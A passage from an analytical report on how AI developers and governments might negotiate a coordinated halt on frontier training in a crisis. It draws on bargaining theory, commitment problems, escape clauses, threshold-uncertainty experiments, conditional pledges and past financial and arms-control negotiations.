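The war-of-attrition model probably exaggerates delay, because it allows only two possible deals. Negotiators can usually split the difference, for example by halting for six weeks when one side wants four and the other eight. In standard models where the parties can make any offer and know each other's position, they agree immediately. But if each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, they may still delay for a long time, because holding out is a way to show strength. AI developers know much about their own systems that their rivals do not, so this uncertainty would be hard to avoid.

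Adding parties can also put pressure on those who hold out. During the talks on the Single European Act, France and Germany raised the possibility of forming their own free-trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. Fearon points out that the risk of being excluded pushes a party to settle, much as impatience does. That risk might persuade a third or fourth AI company to join a halt, but not the leading developer or China, because a halt without them would achieve little.

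Negotiators sometimes announce deadlines to create urgency, but in the world trade talks that Fearon reviews, such deadlines were largely useless. The main concessions in the Kennedy Round came in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out, and the government had not asked Congress to extend it. In the later Uruguay Round, the parties let even deadlines of that kind pass. An AI company's scheduled training run is a similarly weak deadline, because its rivals know that the company can postpone it.

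### A leader about to pull away

So far the two sides have been equally strong, but in an AI emergency the leader may be getting stronger by the week, which creates a different obstacle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and a peaceful division could leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping its side of the bargain. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause several versions of this problem.

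Suppose two states share an income of 1 each year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income, and the winner would take the rest. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning now, but only a 20 percent chance from next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.48 a year (60 percent of the remaining 0.8). If it waits, the rising state could give it the whole income this year. But from next year the rising state could expect 0.64 a year by fighting, so it would leave the declining state at most 0.36. If the declining state cares enough about future income, it fights now. Both states would prefer a peaceful deal that gave the declining state 0.5 every year, but the rising state could not be trusted to keep to the deal once it was stronger.

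Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the parties save by not fighting. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a 25-point shift in the chance of winning is enough to make bargaining fail, and the shift in the example is 40 points.

The leader in the invented case is like the rising state. It can promise its rivals a share of the profits or a say in how it uses its models, but once it has superintelligence, they may be unable to enforce the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence.

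The risk depends heavily on how destructive the hostile act would be. If a war destroyed half of what was at stake, even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would only just reach Powell's threshold. If stealing the leader's model, sabotaging its data centres or racing without precautions destroyed only 5 percent, a shift of a little over 5 percentage points would reach it. Nuclear powers may therefore turn to theft, sabotage and racing long before they consider an attack, and any of these could ruin the talks.

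Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in the models of Fearon and Powell a rising state has an interest in peace because peace gives it time to grow, though they point out that weak but rising states have started wars, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Just as a rising state in these models benefits from peace, a leading AI developer may be happy to talk for months if its models keep improving meanwhile. Its rivals have reason to suspect it of stalling even if it is sincere.

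One remedy is to stop first and negotiate afterwards, as in William MacAskill's proposed month-long pause. The pause would keep the leader from pulling further ahead, provided it also covered research by the leader's existing models. But the parties would also lose less by delaying an agreement, and in the war of attrition a smaller c means a longer wait. A fixed end date would restore their reason to settle, although the leader might prefer to wait for that date and resume.

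Someone still has to propose the pause, and doing so is risky for the leader. Powell shows that when striking first is an advantage, a state that opens negotiations gives its opponent the chance to strike. Similarly, by calling its rivals, the leader would reveal that it had a model worth stealing. If the companies had already agreed to report such models to an adjudicator, the leader would have less discretion over the report and could secure the model before reporting it.

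The terms of an agreement can also shift power if they involve computing chips or access to a model. Powell discusses another model by Fearon, in which states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as power shifts smoothly with each piece of territory, because one side concedes a little at a time. They may fight over territory that shifts the balance all at once, such as a mountain pass. Moving chips to monitored sites in stages is therefore probably easier to negotiate than handing over the weights of the leading model.

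### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Parties may find it easier to agree early, because they do not yet know which of them a rule will favour. Political economists call this a veil of uncertainty. Suppose two companies are choosing between rules that favour whoever is ahead when the crisis comes and rules that favour whoever is behind, and the difference is worth 12 to each. A company that gives itself an even chance of being ahead expects to gain as much as it loses from either set of rules, so its D is zero. If both companies think the first has a 60 percent chance, D is 2.4, and at 90 percent it is 9.6. With c = 1, the average wait is 1.2 months in the 60 percent case and 4.8 months in the 90 percent case. (If each is convinced that it will be the one ahead, they will readily agree on rules that favour the leader, and one of them will regret it.)

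Companies also lose less from each month of delay before a crisis. If each loses only 0.1 a month because the danger seems remote, the average wait is a year even with D at 2.4. This may be why people put off early agreements that hardly anyone opposes. But the two companies together lose only 2.4 over that year, compared with 12 over six months of haggling in the crisis.

Some parties are also less certain than others about which rules would favour them. Two American companies may each expect to overtake the other with the next model, which makes it hard for either to tell. The US and China can both see that the US is ahead, so each has a fair idea of which rules would favour it. Agreeing early would therefore help the two governments less, unless they expect the US to lose its lead.

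Uncertainty can also discourage governments from signing a permanent agreement, because they do not know whether its rules will help them. The American and Soviet drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s had no end date. Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* that the Swiss thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in a field that was changing so quickly. The Italian delegate compared it to putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Germany wanted a term of five to ten years, and Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically unless a state gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected easy withdrawal, and the parties settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to continue the treaty.

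### Contracts with gaps

The Swiss objection is an example of the problem economists call incomplete contracts. Nobody can write terms for every situation, so some will fall outside the text or fit it badly. Fearon notes that unforeseen events also make it unclear what counts as breaking an agreement. For example, if an agreement limits training runs, the owner of a finished model that is doing research could truthfully say it has kept to the limit.

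The parties can renegotiate when they discover a gap, but this creates the hold-up problem. A party that has already spent money or given something up because of the agreement cannot get it back, so others can demand better terms from it. For example, a company could spend 6 on monitoring equipment for its data centres, making possible an agreement worth 10 to the company and its rival together. The total gain would be 4, but if the company expects the rival to reopen the terms after the installation and take half of the 10, it will not install the equipment, because it would receive only 5 for its 6. Sharing the cost in advance would remove the problem. An adjudicator with the power to fill gaps would reduce it, because the rival could no longer block a decision until it got better terms.

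Renegotiation also limits what two companies can achieve through an agreement only between themselves. If both would rather resume training when the trigger is met, they can agree to waive the penalty. Outsiders who would be endangered can prevent this only if the agreement gives them a say, for instance by making a government or an independent auditor a party to it.

An early agreement can be valuable even if everyone expects to renegotiate it, because it can stop training while they talk. Without an agreement, training continues until the parties settle, so the party that most fears an accident is under the most pressure to concede. If an agreement has already stopped training, that pressure shifts to the party most eager to resume. This works only if the signatories honour the original halt for at least as long as the renegotiation takes.

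In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt start from the fact that a government that signs an agreement may lose office before the agreement matters, and its successor may not honour it. They give the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as recent examples. A company can similarly change its leadership or owners between signing and the crisis.

### Escape clauses, review dates and short terms

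An agreement may survive a shock that would otherwise end it if governments can suspend their obligations for a time without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) study escape clauses, which allow this, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. In their model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low but don't know how strongly domestic industries will press for protection in future years. If the pressure is strong enough in a given year, a government without an escape clause would break the agreement. With one, it raises its barriers for that year, accepts a penalty and then returns to the agreement. The other government does not retaliate because it may need the clause itself one day.

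The penalty for using an escape clause has to be neither too small nor too large. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth 2 to a government in a normal year and 15 in a terrible one, and that the whole agreement is worth 10 to it. If the penalty is 1, the government will use the clause every year. If the penalty is 12, the government will abandon the agreement in a terrible year, because it loses only 10 by doing so. If the penalty is anywhere between 2 and 10, the government will keep the rule in normal years and accept the penalty in terrible ones. The escape clause that Karnofsky suggested for companies facing an uncommitted rival carries no penalty, so a company could be expected to use it whenever it had an arguable case.

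Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Because a government can later escape the terms that hurt it most, it has less reason to fight over them at the start, which softens the hard bargaining in Fearon's model. The two countries in their model are identical, so they do not test whether this holds when one is much more powerful. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, find that limiting how soon a government may use the clause again can help.

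The argument applies only partly to AI. A year of high tariffs does some damage before the tariffs come down, but a developer that uses an escape clause during the window to train a self-improving model may have no cooperative arrangement to return to. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as those from the SALT talks, contain no escape clause. In an AI agreement, an escape clause would be safer if it covered the harmful side effects of a halt, such as an interruption to a hospital's AI service, rather than the halt on training itself.

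Koremenos argues for short terms and planned renegotiation. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains and learn this by living under it. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. But if outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the states learn little and renegotiating is less worthwhile. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) treats a limited term as insurance, which states want more when they are uncertain or risk-averse, and less when it is burdensome.

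A limited term also reduces the prize in the war of attrition. If the better terms are worth 1 a month, D is 12 for a one-year agreement and 60 for a five-year one. With c = 1, the average waits are 6 and 30 months. A shorter term reduces the wait only if the advantage ends with the agreement, which is doubtful if a company uses a favourable first year to build a permanent lead.

For AI, learning from experience is the weaker part of the argument. A year without an emergency would reveal little about whether the agreement would work in one, since its trigger would not have been met. Reviews on fixed dates might still catch outdated definitions. But the parties would probably learn more from a review after each major advance in capabilities than from one every five years, because such advances make the old terms unsuitable.

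### A worked comparison

The arguments so far support different conclusions about timing, and a small calculation with illustrative numbers can show how much each one matters. It measures the share of the window that a suitable agreement covers, counting an agreement that meets 60 percent of the need as 60 percent of full coverage.

Suppose first that the parties negotiate from nothing, and that they are equally likely to reach agreement in any given month, however long they have already talked. If the average negotiation takes m months and the window lasts W months, the expected share of the window that remains after they agree is

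1 − (m/W)(1 − e^(−W/m)).

With m = 12, this is 0.21 for a six-month window and 0.57 for a two-year window. The result assumes that an agreement written during the crisis fits it perfectly.

A commitment made in advance takes effect at once if the parties honour it. With a 50 percent chance that they do and a 60 percent fit, it scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 whatever the length of the window. It therefore scores higher than negotiation from nothing in a six-month window and lower in a two-year one, with the two about equal at nine months.

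If an off-the-shelf agreement cuts the average negotiation to three months and its text meets 80 percent of the need, it scores 0.45 in the six-month window and 0.70 in the two-year one. With these numbers, the early commitment beats the off-the-shelf agreement only if the window is shorter than about three months, and negotiating from scratch beats it only if the window lasts almost four years or more.

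The ranking is sensitive to assumptions that nobody can currently pin down. The next table keeps the window at six months and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Negotiate from nothing | Early commitment | Off-the-shelf agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The parties honour the early commitment 80 percent of the time | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| The crisis makes all talks four times as fast | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
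| The ready text saves only one month of talks | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Only coverage in the first month matters | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Only coverage at the end of the window matters | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The off-the-shelf agreement does well only if its text removes most of the delay. If negotiators spend their time waiting for someone else to accept the worse terms, a ready text saves little and ranks below having no text in the calculation, though in practice it would rarely do worse because the parties could discard it. Drafters could avoid some of this delay by also settling in advance who stops first and how to share the costs, but they would then have to negotiate the most contested part of an early commitment.

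The value of each approach also depends on when the damage occurs. If the danger is greatest in the first month, perhaps because a company immediately uses its new model to develop a successor, only the early commitment offers much protection. If the danger comes at the end, when the company is about to start a decisive training run, late agreements are nearly as good as early ones, and even negotiating with nothing agreed in advance works better than the early commitment.

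The formula probably overstates the score for negotiation from nothing, because it allows for agreement on the first day. If talks still took twelve months on average but could never finish in the first three, their score would fall from 0.21 to 0.07 in the six-month window and barely change in the two-year window. The formula also overstates the score for the early commitment if its adjudicator is slow. Two months of argument over whether the trigger has been met would reduce that score from 0.30 to 0.20, slightly below the score for talks that began on the first day.

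The calculation also treats the chance that parties honour a commitment as independent of how well it fits the crisis, but they are more likely to break a promise that makes no sense in the circumstances. Suppose a 60 percent fit means a 60 percent chance that the commitment is exactly right and a 40 percent chance that it is useless. If the overall chance of honouring it is still 50 percent but the parties break it mainly when it is useless, the commitment could be worth as much as 0.50.

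Finally, parties who have made an early commitment can still negotiate. They could start talks as soon as the crisis begins and replace the old terms when they agree on better ones. If the talks still take twelve months on average, the combination scores 0.45 in the six-month window and 0.70 in the two-year window, the same as the off-the-shelf agreement. But a halt already in force makes delay less damaging, which may slow the talks. Slower talks would do little harm in the six-month window if the parties honoured the halt, because the halt itself would provide most of the protection.

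## Experiments on deadlines, thresholds and conditional pledges

Laboratory experiments have measured how often people settle before a deadline and how often they keep a promise that has become costly. Most participants were students who played for small sums and were accountable to no one. But experimenters can change one condition at a time, which nobody can do in a real crisis.

### Bargaining against the clock

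On average, time pressure seems to help negotiators agree. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998) pooled earlier studies and found that negotiators under high time pressure conceded more, cooperated more and were more likely to reach agreement than those under low pressure. But time pressure changed people's strategies less when the negotiation was complex or the deadline was some way off, and it had less effect against an inflexible opponent who bargained hard. Negotiating a joint halt in AI development would be complex, and at least one party would probably bargain hard, so the average result is a poor guide to how such talks would go.

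In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, pairs of students failed to agree far more often under short deadlines. Each of the 360 students played the head of a department and had to divide a salary budget with a partner by exchanging offers and messages on a screen. They had first taken a quiz, and they knew that the company used to give the better performer two thirds of the budget, so one student could appeal to precedent and the other to equality. If they missed the deadline, both earned nothing from the bargaining. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5 percent with ten minutes to talk, 31.4 percent with 90 seconds and 38.1 percent with 45 seconds.

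The students had enough time to type, since even the most hurried pairs made several offers. First proposals were no further apart with 90 seconds than with ten minutes. But pairs that started far apart were more likely to fail to agree when time was short, presumably because they could not close the gap before the deadline. AI companies could easily start far apart too, because the leader might ask for a halt that preserves the lead it has earned, while its rivals might ask for one that lets them catch up.

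Negotiators who represent others may also react differently to time pressure. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* describes an experiment with the payoffs of a game of chicken, in which each side does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do badly if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but the effect depended on whether they were accountable to constituents. Ministers answer to voters or a party, and chief executives answer to a board, so experiments on people bargaining for themselves may make deadlines look more useful than they are.

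Time pressure may also lead to worse deals. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation (2003)* starts from the hypothesis that hurried negotiators think less systematically, rely more on rules of thumb and reach fewer agreements that serve both sides' interests. An AI agreement that serves both sides might let a company finish a training run if it admits inspectors first.

Even when talks succeed, agreement tends to come at the last moment. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker documented this deadline effect in 1988. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) note that the terms of agreements in such experiments vary much more with the bargaining conditions than their timing does. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent settled in the 30 days before the trial and 13 percent on the day itself.

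Their own experiment shows who gains from the clock. They recruited 96 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, to divide 25 tokens worth five cents each. A proposer made an offer, and a responder could accept or reject it. After a rejection, the proposer had to raise the offer or end the game with nothing for either player. Each participant played 25 games with changing partners. The failure rates below follow from the number of agreements that Gneezy and colleagues report:

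| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens for the responder, when the players agreed | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games without agreement | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Games without agreement, last five games only | 2% | 12% | 22% |

A deadline helped the proposer, who could wait until there was time for only one more offer. An AI company that controls the start of a decisive training run might have a similar advantage if its rivals believed it would not postpone the run. Practice almost eliminated failures to agree when there was no deadline, but did not change the failure rate when players had one minute. This is slightly discouraging for anyone who hopes rehearsals alone will prevent deadlock. However, the players were dividing only $1.25, and some may have given up their share to punish a low offer. People would presumably be less willing to do that if much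 more money were at stake.

All these deadlines were fixed and known, whereas nobody will know exactly when an AI window closes. Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, attributes last-minute agreement to both sides' optimism about their bargaining power. In the model, this deadline effect disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers often enough. The result is theoretical rather than experimental, but it suggests that an unknown end to the window could discourage negotiators from delaying agreement until the last minute.

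### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Uncertainty about the danger point can undermine cooperation. In experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012, groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when groups were unsure how much they had to contribute.

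Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about a threshold stops groups from cooperating. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought earned every group member €0.05. But if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

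Some groups knew the threshold was 150. Others knew only a range centred on 150, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. Beforehand, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, and everyone knew that neither was binding.

Game theory predicts a sharp change in behaviour as the range widens. Suppose the other nine players are buying their share of what the group needs to be safe even at the top of the range. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, which is its price less the €0.05 it would have earned. Disaster would cost the player €15. If the range is ten chips wide, falling one chip short raises the risk of disaster by a tenth, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so the player should buy the chip. If the range is twenty chips wide, the expected cost is only €0.75, so the player holds back, and the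 other nine do too for the same reason. The prediction changes when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

The students behaved much as the theory predicts:

| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that were certain to avoid disaster | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
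| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. In the last three rows, 29 of the 30 groups had no chance.

The result on pledges may be the most relevant for anyone drafting a commitment in advance. Students from the same university nearly always kept their word when they knew the threshold precisely, and usually broke it when they knew the threshold less precisely. This suggests that whether parties honour a promise depends on whether each can see that its own contribution matters, as well as on their character and the penalty for breaking it.

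Disagreement about where a capability threshold lies creates the same temptation. If experts cannot tell whether the danger starts with the next model or several generations later, each developer can argue that its own next training run adds little to the risk, while it keeps all the profit from that run. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, compare AI with climate negotiations on this point. They add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

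However, the dividing line depends on the stakes. If disaster had cost each student €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at 158 chips, and according to the theory even the groups with the widest range could have cooperated. A government that expects crossing the threshold to cause human extinction may therefore accept a halt without knowing where the threshold is, while one that expects an expensive accident may not. The students all knew the size of the loss and the range, but AI companies and governments disagree about both. The experiment doesn't show what happens when half the group thinks there is no threshold.

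One remedy is for the parties to agree on a visible trigger, such as a model's success on four fifths of a fixed set of research tasks. This is unlikely to be the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous, so crossing it must carry a penalty. In the game with a range of 140 to 160, holding back a chip saves €0.95 and costs €0.75 on average, so a fine of just over €0.20 per missing chip would make full cooperation stable. With a range of 100 to 200, the fine would have to exceed €0.80. The parties therefore need a heavier penalty when they know less about the real danger. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise recommend enforcement when uncertainty is large, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

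### Warnings that arrive halfway through

The alternative is to wait for better evidence. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, mostly in their twenties. Participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each had $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player would lose 90 percent of their remaining money.

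Ten groups knew that they needed $120. The other thirty knew only that the threshold was somewhere between $0 and $240. After five rounds, ten of those groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten that it was between $108 and $132. The average chance of avoiding disaster was:

| What the group knew | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| The exact threshold throughout | 90% |
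| A wide range throughout | 42% |
| A wide range, then a vague warning | 38% |
| A wide range, then a precise warning | 61% |

The vague warning made no detectable difference. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe, which was just $22 per player.

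These results give some support to postponing a commitment until the danger is clearer, but only if the new evidence is precise. How precise it has to be will vary, since the successful warning in this game left a margin of 10 percent either side of the midpoint, whereas cooperation in the Magdeburg experiment had already collapsed at about 7 percent. The players also had no reason to doubt the warning, because it came from the experimenters. A warning about AI might come from the leading developer, whose rivals would wonder about its motives. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warnings can also be false or fail to appear, and that they tend to arrive when few options remain.

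The odds in these games were also unusually clear, since every number in a range was equally likely. Nobody can give such clear odds for an AI capability. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments in which players did not know the odds. In some, groups did worse than when they knew the odds, while in others not knowing had no significant effect.

Announcing pledges during the game can help groups avoid disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software controlled the first three of ten rounds. It made three players contribute the maximum, which left them poorer than the other three, who contributed nothing. The players then chose for themselves, and without pledges the richer ones went on contributing much less. But when players could announce pledges in the fourth and seventh rounds, the richer ones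 signalled that they would make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and many more groups avoided disaster. In another experiment, by Milinski and colleagues, an interim target halfway through modestly improved the chance of success.

Both experiments used a known threshold, so their results may not apply when the threshold is disputed. They are still some evidence for a standing procedure with regular meetings, where a leading developer could offer to carry more of the burden before resentment sets in. They also suggest that a bad early pattern can last. If one company spends the first month of a crisis training models while the others hold back, it may be hard to persuade the group to share the burden later.

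### Pledges that depend on other people's pledges

The pledges in these games were unconditional, so other players could take advantage of anyone who made one. A conditional pledge removes that risk by promising a contribution only if others contribute too.

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compares kinds of commitment using game theory and a laboratory experiment. Negotiations over individual commitments, as in the Paris Agreement, or complex common commitments, as in the Kyoto Protocol, tended to have only limited success. Schmidt and Ockenfels conclude that a uniform common commitment, such as a minimum carbon price for every country, may produce more ambitious cooperation.

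An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose five AI companies are considering a halt. A company loses 10 for each month it halts, but the added safety is worth 4 to each of the five. If companies make individual pledges, one that offers another month loses 10 and gains 4, so it offers nothing. If they negotiate a single length for everyone's halt, each company still loses 10 from another month but gains 20, because all five halt for that month, so all five want a longer halt.

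A common halt is harder to agree on when some companies have more to lose than others. If the leader would lose 25 by stopping for a month, it will refuse. It would agree to stop for half a month while the others stopped for a full month, since it would then lose 12.5 and gain 18. But once the leader has an exception, the second company will argue for one too, and the talks become as complex as the Kyoto negotiations. Drafters who expect a short window may do better to keep one rule for all and compensate the leader separately, for example with money, although the companies would still have to agree on the amount.

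In Reischmann and Oechssler's Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism, each player chooses a number k and pledges, "I will contribute if at least k people do." Nobody has to contribute unless enough others do, so a cautious player can join without being exploited.

Suppose that two of the five companies would halt if at least three did, the third if at least four did, the fourth only if all five did, and the fifth never. Nobody halts, although four of them would under some conditions. But if the third company lowers its number from four to three, the first three can halt together. The mechanism relies on players making such adjustments over repeated rounds. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that, if players adjust in a plausible way without exposing themselves to exploitation, the process can settle only on an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without somebody else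 doing worse.

In laboratory tests of the binary mechanism, people contributed significantly more often than when they could only contribute unconditionally, including when they valued the result differently and didn't know one another's valuations. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* extends the idea to contributions of any size, with players sending messages such as "I am willing to contribute x units if the total is y." When players had complete information, almost 80 percent of the outcomes were efficient.

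That is the most encouraging result in this group of experiments, but it depends partly on the laboratory software, which collects every contribution that a player's message requires, so players cannot break their pledges. AI companies could promise to halt and carry on in secret, so they would need verification. They would also need time for several rounds of adjustment, which is a reason to start early. During the year before a crisis, for example, they could keep revising how many others must stop before they do, and the numbers would become binding only when the trigger was met.

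The same design could improve the proposed strike pledge for AI researchers, which sets one minimum number of signatures for every lab. If each researcher could set their own condition, nobody would have to guess the right minimum, and the least willing lab could no longer block everyone else. Researchers could still make the Chinese labs' participation a condition.

### Planning for particular AI crises

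Crisis planning exercises are closer to the subject than games with poker chips, but they are weaker evidence of how people behave. In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues imagined a range of AI crises, including loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats, and rated the capabilities governments would need in each. In the large majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use a capability in time unless it had prepared. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of the 12, so the response could fail if even one was missing.

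The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and describes the results as preliminary. Nobody played a rival government or had to give anything up, so the exercise cannot show how often states would agree. Getting institutions moving and taking joint international action came near the top under nearly every strategy the team considered, which suggests where states could start. If that result holds up with a larger panel of experts, governments could settle who will act, and with what authority, while still arguing about where the threshold lies.

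## How fast past crisis negotiations produced agreement

Banks and governments in crises have taken from about two days to several years to agree. In September 1998, 14 financial firms arranged the rescue of a failing hedge fund in about a day and a half. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) spent almost three and a half years negotiating a pandemic agreement, which still cannot take effect because they have not finished one of its annexes.

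In the table below, talks begin when the parties first meet, when one of them publicly states its demands, or when they formally decide to negotiate. The hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis, so its time is counted from the end of that crisis.

| Case | Talks began | Agreement | Parties | What they agreed | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management | 22 September 1998 | 23 September 1998 | 14 firms joined, 2 declined | To put $3.6 billion into the fund and take control of it | Yes |
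| European rescue fund | 7 May 2010 | 10 May 2010 | 27 EU governments, 16 of them using the euro | Loans and guarantees of up to €500 billion, plus up to €250 billion from the International Monetary Fund | Yes, and governments enlarged it in 2011 |
| Cuban missile crisis | 22 October 1962 | 28 October 1962 | 2, without Cuba | Soviet missiles out of Cuba, no American invasion, and (secretly) American missiles out of Turkey | Yes, though UN inspectors never checked the sites |
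| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | 21 May 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 94 delegations | To report accidents likely to spread radiation across borders | In force, but each state judges what to report |
| Moscow–Washington hotline | 28 October 1962 | 20 June 1963 | 2 | A direct teleprinter link | Yes, with later upgrades |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 1 December 2021 | 20 May 2025 | WHO's member states | Rules for preventing and responding to pandemics | Not yet in force |
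| Rescue of Lehman Brothers | 12 September 2008 | None; bankruptcy on 15 September | About a dozen firms, a buyer and two governments | Nothing final | No agreement |

### Two rescues at the New York Fed

Long-Term Capital Management was an investment fund that borrowed heavily to bet that unusual gaps between the prices of similar assets would close. After Russia stopped paying its debts in August 1998, these gaps widened worldwide at once. On 2 September the fund's partners told investors that the fund had lost 52 percent since January and needed more capital. They searched for it for the next two and a half weeks without success.

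*Statement by William J. McDonough* (McDonough, 1998) gave Congress an almost hourly account of what followed. McDonough was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the arm of the US central bank that deals with Wall Street. On Friday 18 September he telephoned senior bankers about the state of the markets, and all of them brought up the fund. On Sunday, officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited the fund's offices and found that its positions were much bigger than traders had thought. McDonough feared that if the fund's more than 75 trading partners all rushed to sell at once, some credit markets might stop working for a day or more.

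Early on Tuesday his colleague Peter Fisher brought together Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, the three firms he thought knew most about the fund. They added the Swiss bank UBS and split into three working groups. By the afternoon, two groups had concluded that nobody could take the bonds and shares out of the fund, while the third thought that a consortium could buy into it. All four firms regarded the consortium as a last resort, since a single buyer would have spared them the expense. They revised the draft terms at 7 p.m. and presented them to 13 firms at 8.30.

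On Wednesday morning a separate group of investors offered to buy the fund's portfolio, and the consortium talks stopped for two hours until that offer lapsed. The banks resumed shortly after 1 p.m. and argued over the terms for five hours. Fourteen agreed to take part, three with smaller sums, and two declined. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* puts the total contribution at $3.6 billion. The consortium wound the fund up by early 2000 and got its money back.

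Ten years later the New York Fed summoned many of the same firms to save Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had contributed to the 1998 rescue. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, US Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, McDonough's successor, met the heads of about a dozen firms. Paulson said the government would provide no money. The bankers had until Asian markets opened on Sunday evening, New York time. They again formed working groups, one of which prepared for a bankruptcy.

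Lehman had two possible buyers, Bank of America and the British bank Barclays. Bank of America turned to Merrill Lynch instead and agreed to buy it that same weekend. Barclays wanted Lehman without its worst property assets, and by Sunday morning the other firms had tentatively agreed to help finance those. But somebody had to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale was complete. British rules required Barclays to ask its shareholders first, which would have taken weeks. Britain's financial regulator would not waive the rule, and the US government would not give the guarantee itself. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

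In 1998, the firms that met to rescue Long-Term Capital Management could complete the deal almost by themselves. They needed the consent of the fund's partners, who had run out of alternatives. The 2008 plan for Lehman Brothers depended on a buyer, the buyer's shareholders and a regulator in London, and the New York Fed had little leverage over any of them. The usual explanation for deadlock, that a dozen rivals can't agree on who should pay, doesn't fit 2008 very well, because the firms in the room made about as much progress as they had in 1998.

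The firms also had much more to decide in 2008. In 1998, each firm had to decide whether to put in a few hundred million dollars to protect itself as a creditor. In 2008, the firms had to value a bank with more than $600 billion in assets and then subsidise a competitor's purchase of it. Several feared they would fail next and wanted to keep their cash. They also had some reason to hold out for public money, because the Fed had lent about $29 billion six months earlier to support the sale of another investment bank, Bear Stearns. According to McDonough, nobody at the 1998 meetings discussed public money.

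McDonough testified that no Fed official pressured anyone, but he was defending the Fed against the charge that it had arranged a bailout. Banks that depend on the Fed's goodwill may have felt some pressure from the invitation alone. Economists still dispute whether the Fed could legally have lent Lehman enough to survive. If it could, the US refusal to provide money mattered at least as much as the British refusal to waive a rule.

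The three companies in the invented AI case resemble the 1998 banks in some ways. They are few, and each can stop its own training runs. But a Chinese developer that carries on, or a competition authority that objects to the arrangement, could prevent a halt, as the British regulator prevented a deal in 2008. It would be useful and fairly easy to list in advance everyone whose consent a halt requires and find out what each would need in order to consent quickly.

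### What the quick agreements left out

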